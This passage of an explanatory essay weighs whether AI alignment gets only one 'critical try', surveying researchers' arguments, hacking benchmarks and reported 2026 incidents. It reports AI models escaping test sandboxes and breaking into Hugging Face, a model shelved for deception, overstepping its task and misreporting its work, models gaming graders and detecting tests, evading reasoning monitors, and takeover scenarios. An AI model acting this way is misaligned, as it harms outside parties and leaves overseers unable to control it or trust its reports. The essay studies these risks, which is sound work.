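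His remaining case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to slow any attack there long enough for them to bring up reinforcements. In May 1940 German forces came through before enough troops had arrived, and France surrendered within six weeks. The warning time was shorter than the response time, although the French had spent a decade preparing.

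One reader of the essay objected, citing military historians, that the forts were meant to push the Germans into Belgium, where the French army could meet them in one large battle. By that account, the forts did their job and the army lost the battle. Either way, French planners had drawn careful lessons from the previous war and still lost. But if the reader is right, the case is more an example of a mistaken forecast than of a defence that passed its tests and failed in use.

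Another reader pointed out that Germany had only one try as well, and it worked. Having only one try makes failure worse, but not more likely. In a war, each side only has to make fewer mistakes than the other. An AI attempting a takeover might also get only one chance, and might fail. The two positions aren't quite symmetrical, because another AI may try later if one fails, but people can't try again if they lose.

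Yudkowsky chose cases that ended in failure, so they can't show how often first attempts fail. A former aerospace engineer who replied to the essay gave failure rates for cubesats, small satellites that universities often build. Until about 2009, around half never made contact or failed within days of launch. The failure rate later fell to about 20%, which he attributed partly to experienced companies and partly to builders buying parts that had already flown. So experience with earlier satellites made later ones much more reliable, but a 20% failure rate would still be far too high for a system that could kill everyone.

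### When is a try critical?

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the term "first critical try" and found that it is broader than it seems. Any action that would end in disaster if some assumption were false is a critical try with respect to that assumption. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water assumes that it doesn't contain a deadly poison, and won't live to learn from the mistake if it does. People drink bottled water anyway, because the assumption is very unlikely to be false.

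Every existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so on this view how worried to be depends on how likely failure is, not on whether AI alignment is a critical try. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough, as NASA did with the Moon landing. Carlsmith thinks the real argument about AI is whether people can do the same with it.

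He adds that a risk can be hard to judge without being hard to avoid. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new system is *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later. This kind of training may never produce schemers, in which case the company would be safe without doing anything clever. But the company doesn't know this, so releasing the system would still be an unacceptable gamble.

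Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued over whether the term "critical try" would fit any extinction risk, such as an approaching asteroid. One reader suggested that an asteroid sets a time limit, and that people can launch another deflection mission if one fails with years to spare. A try is critical if making it is likely to prevent any further tries, as switching on a superintelligence could. By this definition, people could face a critical try with no deadline, and could put it off for as long as they all agreed to.

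### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI could come to have a decisive strategic advantage, and thinks some are easier to avoid than others.

| Who could overpower humanity | What a disaster would require | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks this is |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | That system tries to take over | Plausibly avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any one system |
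| Several systems able to coordinate | All of them try, together | Harder, though people could delay it by relying less on AI for defence and by blocking communication between systems |
| Several systems acting alike within a short period | They all seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Harder still, because blocking communication isn't enough |
| Several systems acting alike over a long period | They seek power one after another | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to deal with each case |

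Protecting against one dangerous AI system tends to require other AIs, which creates a risk that several will act together. People may need a superhuman AI to defend their computers against a superhuman AI hacker, and they may need another AI to supervise one whose work they can't follow. No single system could then take over, but the AIs providing protection and the AIs they guard against might do so together. Yudkowsky makes the related objection that if many AI systems are meant to keep one another in check, the whole arrangement has to work the first time.

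Systems might also act at the same time without planning it together. A war or natural disaster could weaken governments and give many AI systems the same opportunity. One system's open rebellion could prompt others to join it. If two systems escape their developers' control six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before they face the second, but they may not have time to do so if the escapes are only days apart.

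Carlsmith generally counts copies with the same goals and a common origin as one system, so the case of one system acting alone can include many copies of a model. A million copies run by one company could count as one agent or a million, depending on whether they have the same goals.

The advantage may also arrive without a clear starting point. Each new system might have a somewhat better chance of succeeding than the last, and people might not know that the first critical try was under way. Surviving it wouldn't end the danger, since developers might then build a stronger system. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how likely any of this is to end badly.

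### Five ways that trying and fixing could fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if people can see alignment problems and work on them, they will probably survive. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on situations where people can't see the problems or can't work on them. This is sensible advice about where to work, but it doesn't show that those situations are likely.

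Two of his five reasons were already familiar. A system's capabilities might jump suddenly, in which case its design would have to be right before the jump. Or a system might behave well to deceive people, so watching it would reveal nothing.

Wentworth worried at least as much about training that hides problems. He imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. The programmers fix some of the faults, but they also stop the software from reporting the others. He thought the same happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of mistake and the raters can recognise 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the raters will see no faults, although the ten kinds they can't recognise remain.

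People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly in every test, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI could suggest such questions, but people would have to be able to judge its answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. Some harms also take decades to appear, as with leaded petrol.

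His last reason is that trial and error improves whatever people measure, which may only be a stand-in for what they want. He takes an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI could learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but it couldn't learn in the same way how to help Bob decide whether to vote for her, because there is no quick measure of whether he has chosen well.

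### A rough estimate of 11%

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth that building a superintelligence by careful trial and error would be reckless and would probably fail, but they disagreed about whether anyone could know in advance that it would fail. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Harms imagined a project that starts with an imperfectly *corrigible* AI (one that mostly lets people correct it and shut it down) and tries to improve it step by step.

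He gave this project almost every advantage. The AI, called Yunna, is roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people who think fast and work well together. Its developers can read its reasoning, control how many copies are running and set traps to catch it misbehaving. The person in charge is wise and cautious.

Harms grouped Wentworth's five reasons into three and guessed how likely each was to ruin the project: 25% for a jump in capabilities, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about the goal or how to measure it. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

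0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

He called this thinking out loud, and the estimate depends heavily on how the dangers are grouped. If all five of Wentworth's reasons were separate threats, each with even odds, the chance of success would be about 3%. If Harms's three dangers tended to ruin the same projects, it could be as high as 30%. All of these figures are for an exceptionally careful project that doesn't have to worry about competitors.

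Harms had expected a mostly corrigible AI to search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth replied in the comments that training can reward only what the system produces. A convincing report of a search that never happened would score as well as a report of a real one, and writing it might be easier than doing the search.

Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see a student's understanding directly, but can set harder questions, check for hidden devices, leave the room and ask for an explanation of the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth thought this kind of reasoning mostly fails in practice, because people are wrong about how what they measure relates to what they care about. He would rather ignore such evidence than rely on it.

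Medical research gives each of them some support. In the 1980s doctors treated many heart attack patients with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. But a large trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. The measure had misled doctors about as badly as Wentworth would expect. Doctors could correct the mistake because researchers were eventually able to count deaths, the outcome they cared about. People would not have that final check with an AI that could take over.

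### How much carries over from weaker systems?

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that an AI takeover could be an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. But he accused Yudkowsky of often treating the first point as if it meant people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot, for example by building and studying small models of alignment failures.

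They also disagreed about problems that appear late. Yudkowsky had guessed that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after systems had begun to deceive their developers, which would make those problems hard to study. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, humanity loses regardless of the other problems, and if they succeed, they can observe the problems that deception would have hidden. He also expected developers to keep training their systems as capabilities rise, so alignment would never have to survive a single large jump in capability.

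Christiano was less hopeful about institutions. A company can build a profitable AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force the company to solve it in time. Researchers may be able to learn what they need, but companies may go ahead without that knowledge.

Sam Marks made a similar criticism in a comment on Christiano's list, saying that the phrase "first critical try" plays down the importance of earlier tries. He added that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to catch it and improve. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, Marks argued that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work on weaker systems can lower it substantially. In his view, how much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the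 time and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones.

In the same discussion Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, said that the two sides must be disagreeing about how much carries over, since both accept that something does. Historical analogies can't settle that. One of Yudkowsky's defenders also thought the question was how much, and compared it to asking whether an artist will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

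Buck Shlegeris, who works on the same methods as Greenblatt, thinks the dangerous case might not differ from earlier ones in the respects that matter, according to another participant's summary. Yudkowsky expects many differences and thinks one may be enough to kill everyone. People who agree on most of the facts can still reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose the first critical try differs from every earlier test in ten ways, each with an independent 5% chance of being fatal. Humanity then has about a 60% chance of surviving. If each difference has a 20% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving is about 11%.

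Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, listed some of the likely differences. A new system may have a new design or training method. It may revise its values after a few weeks of intense work with thousands of copies of itself. It may also recognise when people are testing it, which he considers a huge difference from other kinds of engineering. He compares this to a spacecraft whose software contains a setting that is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are on board. Engineers would have little reason to trust the tests, because the setting affects many other parts of the program in ways nobody can read.

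Kokotajlo thinks people would probably get through a single critical try, with a chance of perhaps two in three, if ordinary overoptimism were the only other problem. But he expects several, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. Two independent tries at those odds would already make failure more likely than not:

1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%.

He puts the chance of failure on current plans at 80 or 90%, after allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, competition between companies. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on better rules. These are personal judgements that he says he has no good way of calculating.

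Kraus doubts there will be a sharp divide between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be a point of no return. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect one. He argues that if capabilities don't jump, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. He also criticises their book for sometimes assuming that society will move towards superintelligence without noticing the danger. He thinks job losses, scams and other visible harms could frighten people into regulating AI well before superintelligence arrives.

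### Can weaker AI help people prepare?

Many of the more hopeful researchers expect AI to do much of the work of aligning its successors. Christiano argued that AI able to double the pace of AI research would also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Greenblatt thinks most of the hope lies in eventually handing AI safety work over to AI systems that people can trust to do it well. He points out that "the first critical try" could then mean the whole handover, the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they later build.

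Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find good alignment methods on its own would already be too clever to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Christiano disagrees with the second point, because in most research recognising a good solution is much easier than finding one. Wentworth's example of the medieval lord is an exception to that pattern.

Both could be right about different tasks. If an AI finds a security hole in a company's computers, engineers can confirm it within hours and close it. If it proves a theorem, a computer can check the proof. But if it predicts that a training method will keep a superintelligence honest, the decisive test is to build the superintelligence. So people can probably rely on weaker AI more for defending computers and monitoring other systems than for the central claims about alignment. That help is still valuable,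 because better defences can delay the point at which any system has a decisive advantage.

Yudkowsky concedes part of this, writing in the discussion that an AI beyond some level of ability could easily align the next one. He would count it as a victory to have AI systems able to stabilise the world and wise enough to notice when they couldn't align their successors. But he doubts that a data centre full of AI geniuses would be that wise.

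People would also have to listen to such a warning. Kokotajlo describes war games at the AI Futures Project in which AI systems told the chief executives of AI companies that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed a pause. The people playing the executives overruled the AI systems, usually because a competitor was close behind.

### Why slow progress doesn't settle it

If AI improves slowly, without sudden jumps, people would have more time to study each system and agree on what to do. Yudkowsky thinks this is less reassuring than it sounds. He imagines a French official in 1929 arguing that the Germans will cross the border one battalion at a time, so France can learn from the first and adjust its defences before the next. The battalions would arrive gradually, but France would have only days to build fortifications that take years. Christiano expects gradual progress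 in AI, but he also thinks the time between AI having a large effect on the world and transforming it beyond recognition is more likely to be years than decades, and could be months.

Taking small steps also helps only if the early ones reveal something about the later ones. Another reader of the essay compared careless gradualism to testing whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere by setting off one a tenth the size, then two-tenths, and so on. If ignition has a threshold, each safe test shows only that the bomb was below it. The Los Alamos physicists had better reason for confidence because their calculation covered every temperature.

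An AI system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. Suppose a misaligned system values continued cooperation with people 30% as much as a successful takeover, and places no value on a failed attempt. It does better by cooperating until its chance of success passes 30%. If successive versions would have a 10%, 20%, 29% and 31% chance, the smallest improvement, from 29% to 31%, is the one that changes what the system does. Developers watching the first three versions would have seen only good behaviour.

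Some misaligned systems would be less patient. One that valued cooperation only 2% as much as a successful takeover would attempt a takeover as soon as its chance of success passed 2%, and would almost certainly fail. Developers could learn a lot from catching it, and slower progress would give them more time to catch others like it. If they then trained later systems not to behave that way, they might remove the wish to take over or only the impatience.

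## What have AI systems so far shown about warning signs?

For people to learn about dangers from weaker AI systems in time, a dangerous ability has to become visible before it is strong enough to do serious harm, and a tendency to misbehave has to show up in a test before it matters outside testing. Developers now have several years of evidence on both, though all of it comes from systems that have not been able to overpower humanity.

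### Do abilities arrive abruptly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small models in the GPT-3 family got almost no sums with three-digit numbers right, and accuracy began to climb steeply only at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests of this year's model will be little help in predicting what next year's can do.

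Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by roughly how many digits were wrong, the improvement was steady instead of sudden. Wei and his colleagues had already mentioned scoring as a possible explanation for the jumps.

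Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of succeeding is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% |
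| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

If testers record only whether the model finishes the task, they will probably see no success when it gets 80% of the steps right and something close to mastery when it gets 99% right. Counting correct steps will show them that the model was already good and got better.

Schaeffer and his colleagues were probably right about most of the cases they examined, but harm can still arrive abruptly when the underlying skill improves smoothly. A hacker who completes only 18 of the 20 steps needed to shut down a power station leaves it running. Testers can use a smooth measure as a warning only if they know the steps in advance, and Schaeffer and his colleagues found their smooth measures by going back over results that other people had already published.

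### From no successes to every run

Computer hacking now provides a real example. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests in which a model must break into a simulated company network and take control of it without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's small, weakly defended network, which takes 32 steps. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the reliability of each step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the success rate. With ten attempts each, the difference could also be due to chance.

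The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next generation, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. By the method behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which is still far above the zero successes of GPT-5.6 Sol.

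The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. Now that two models succeed every time, the success rate can't show which is better, but time and cost still can. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. So progress looks sudden on one measure and fairly steady on another, much as in the dispute over emergent abilities.

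Tests of single skills had shown a smaller gap between the generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% on individual network attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Differences of this size could produce a result like Zero Energy's when a task has many steps. A chain of 20 steps succeeds about 4% of the time if each step is 85% reliable, 29% of the time at 94%, and every time at 100%. The tested tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, so these rates can't be used to predict its result.

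The two models scored 51% and 52% on evading detection, almost no improvement. Zero Energy had nobody watching for intruders, so a real company with a good security team might have caught the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones.

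OpenAI had some warning of the jump. In August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been one level lower. So OpenAI knew months before the institute's result that the new model appeared more capable, but not that it would pass the hardest British test on every attempt.

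Whether defenders had enough warning depends on how fast they can fix their networks. A bank that can repair its systems in weeks has had enough warning, but a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years may not have.

### Does bad behaviour show in tests?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced some safeguards to see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the incident to argue for stronger security rules across the industry. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

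Other developers had similar trouble that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed models escaping from isolated test environments. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project.

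People noticed these failures and survived them, so it was possible to learn from them. The failures support the prediction by some researchers that AI systems would misbehave clumsily before they could do it well. They also show that a failure during a test is not necessarily safe, because Hugging Face was outside the test. Developers can learn little from them about a model that behaves well because it detects that someone is checking.

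Models have become quite good at recognising when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Recognising a test when asked doesn't necessarily mean behaving differently during one, but other work has connected the two. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information from its users. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly less often when it believed it was in one, so some of the improvement probably came from the model noticing the tests.

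The more tests a model recognises in this way, the less warning testers get. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it thinks nobody is checking, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of all tests. They will underestimate the problem tenfold, but 300 tests will give them a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A later model that is equally dangerous but recognises 99.9% of tests will look much safer, and testers will need about 30,000 tests for the same chance.

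### Pleasing the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

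| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On coding tasks, the later versions also chose what the grader favored over what users or developers wanted more often, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers used documents because telling a model directly what the grader favors can fail, as some models interpret the statement as a trap and choose whatever they predict the testers hope to see.

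The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and models go through safety training before release, so these figures don't describe the o3 that people used. Still, the study makes it harder to rely on a good record in weaker systems. A model that tracks what its grader wants may behave well as long as the grader has some power over it, but a grader would have no power over a system with a decisive strategic advantage. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same reward as one that means well.

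The same result also gives some reason for hope, because the researchers detected a hidden tendency in a system far too weak to take over and watched it grow during a single training run. Growth like this gives gradual warning to anyone who runs the test. But the result doesn't show that the test would work on a model that could tell the documents were invented.

Ordinary monitoring may be getting harder too. OpenAI can read the notes its models write while they reason. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but has more control over what appears in those notes. In tests designed to provoke it, the model could sometimes get past monitors that look for misbehaviour. If a model behaves better but is harder to monitor, its developers can't be sure how much of the improvement is real.

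### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than the previous one on a test of staying within its authorised task and a test of truthfully reporting what it had done.

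This is a very clear case of a test giving warning in time. OpenAI found the fault before customers did and gave up a product it had described as among the best in the world at several kinds of work. Managers at Morton Thiokol and McDonnell Douglas did not respond this way to their engineers' warnings.

It is weaker evidence about patient deception, since a model that deceived people only when it was sure it wouldn't be caught would have passed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and how reassuring that is depends on what changed in between. If the company found the cause of the deception and removed it, then learning from the warning sign worked. If it mainly adjusted the training until the scores improved, the new model may have learned only to do well on those tests.

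Release is also late to stop a model, because company staff use it before the public does. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. OpenAI has moved one check earlier in response to this kind of risk. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its reasoning.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

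Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were chosen by American officials to withstand future quantum computers. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret.

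A milder sign had come in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. By December, unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

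The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The warning is more useful the longer it takes somebody else to find the same weaknesses. Nobody knows how long that will be, but two companies found them independently within months of each other, which suggests that a third could. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations will be slower, and for them the risk could still be sudden, even though the warning came before any known attack.

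Changing the standards may also not protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. If any of the weaknesses affect those messages, that person could still read them after the change.

The cryptography case was easier to recognise than GPT-6.1 Astra's deception because a mathematician can check whether an attack works even if the model is deceptive. Testing can probably give better warning of what AI systems can do than of what they would do, although a model that held back during tests could make both kinds of warning unreliable.

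### Releasing AI in small steps

OpenAI has long defended gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that releasing less powerful versions first would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios and give people and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt to them and write rules. In 2025 it added that it now saw human-level AI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems rather than as a single dramatic moment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applies a similar idea to each model, which starts in an isolated research environment, moves to use inside the company and only then goes to the public.

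Releasing AI systems to the public has considerable advantages. Millions of users find faults that a few hundred testers would miss, and a public that has used AI is better placed to regulate it than one that has only read about it.

The main objection to gradual release is that the steps may come too fast for people to learn from them. The AI Security Institute needed five months to build a test that the next generation of models beat at the first attempt. OpenAI shelved one model and released its successor seven weeks later. Each release also gives competitors a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for learning. Gradual release could still work at a slower pace, but a company can't easily slow down on its own.

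### Putting up bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to be sure of getting it right. It proposes that developers train a model and then examine it with many different methods, such as studying its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If any method found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again, repeating this until the signs stopped appearing.

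The proposal to learn from warning signs instead of accidents depends on the claim that if a system of roughly human ability is misaligned enough to do irreparable harm, some known method could reveal this beforehand. No single method has to be reliable. The essay argues that half a dozen good ones would probably be enough, because a model would have to hide its intentions from all of them at once. It supports this by noting that there have been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is some evidence, since an undetected fault would often have caused visible trouble later, but it is weaker evidence against a misaligned model that is waiting for a chance to act, because such a model might not have caused any trouble yet.

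The most serious objection, which the essay itself raises, is that each time developers reject a model that fails their tests and keep one that passes, they may be selecting for models that evade the tests.

Suppose each attempt at training has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model and a 1% chance of producing a misaligned one that no test catches. The other 89% of attempts fail a test. Developers will need about nine attempts to get a model that passes, and that model will be aligned 10 times out of 11. Now suppose alignment is harder, so that only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, while 1% still produce a misaligned one that no test catches. Developers will need about 50 attempts, and the chance that the passing model is aligned falls to one half, although the tests are as good as before. If a company needs a very large number of attempts, it has reason to distrust the model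 that finally passes.

This treats each attempt as independent, with the same odds every time. But developers who find the true causes of misalignment will do better with each round, and those who only learn what sets off the tests will do worse. According to the essay, a full set of good bumpers might hold for thousands of rounds, while two or three could fail after a handful.

The essay also recommends asking researchers to build a misaligned model on purpose and try to get it past every bumper. If they succeed, the bumpers need work, but failure is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. The essay acknowledges that its main assumptions will probably start to fail for systems that reason much better than people. The hope is that by then, trustworthy AI systems that do research at a roughly human level will have found a better approach.

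### Preparing to absorb the damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put less effort into making the models themselves safe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools even when the tools improve quickly. They treat catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would strengthen computer security, monitor how people use AI, protect whistleblowers and keep expertise spread across many institutions. Governments would also avoid concentrating AI in a few companies, which could become single points of failure.

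Many of these measures are useful regardless of who is right in the larger dispute. Moving to post-quantum cryptography, a resilience measure, protects against criminals and foreign governments as well as AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders, who can run them first and fix what they find, and the December statement is a fair example of this so far.

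Resilience, like Wildavsky's trial and error, works only if there is something left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor answer mainly that catastrophes which would leave nothing are unlikely, so their proposal depends on that forecast more than it may appear to. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about attackers than about hospitals or law firms. A criminal who wants to use a hacking model doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator, and a single run against Zero Energy cost $50.

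### Act early or wait for evidence?

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report* for an international group of governments. Its second edition, from February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI's abilities improve quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that do no good, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also warns that testing before release has become harder, partly because more models can distinguish tests from real use.

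A government can safely gather evidence only while the warning time exceeds its response time. If a danger will become unstoppable in three years and a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law, it can study the question for one year. But nobody knows the warning time. A government that guesses ten years when the truth is two will still be collecting good evidence when it is too late to act on it.

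People can respond faster if they agree in advance on what they will do when a certain result appears. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a commitment of this kind. When early tests of GPT-6 Astra came close to it, the company had already decided that hacking ability mattered. But a company can rewrite its own thresholds, and a threshold helps only with dangers that someone thought to measure.

A government could act early without imposing a ban, for example by requiring developers to report what they find. This would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, and would help the government respond faster if it didn't.

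### What developers have to report

California, New York and the European Union have all passed rules of this kind for the developers of the most powerful models.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
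| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |

A voluntary EU code of practice sets more exact deadlines. Developers who sign it promise to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death.

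These rules should help with ordinary failures. A regulator who receives reports from several companies may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone, as NASA's analysts do with pilots' reports. California also requires the largest developers to send regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and this requirement covers some of the period before release.

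The rules can't cover a failure that nobody notices. A model that recognises its tests and behaves well in them produces no incident to report, and neither does one that waits to misbehave. These deadlines couldn't help with a takeover either, because they start only when someone discovers the incident, and by then a report would be of little use.

They also leave out many near misses. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so a model that escapes and harms nobody may not qualify. Deception counts without an injury, but not if it happens in a test designed to bring it out, so GPT-6.1 Astra's results would not count if they came only from such tests. The cryptographic weaknesses were a discovery, not an accident, and the two companies reported them by choice. Lawyers could argue either way about the Hugging Face break-in, which injured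 no one and happened during a test of hacking ability, which is not quite the same as a test designed to bring out deception. A nuclear plant, by contrast, would have to report the failure of one of its safety systems even if nothing else went wrong.

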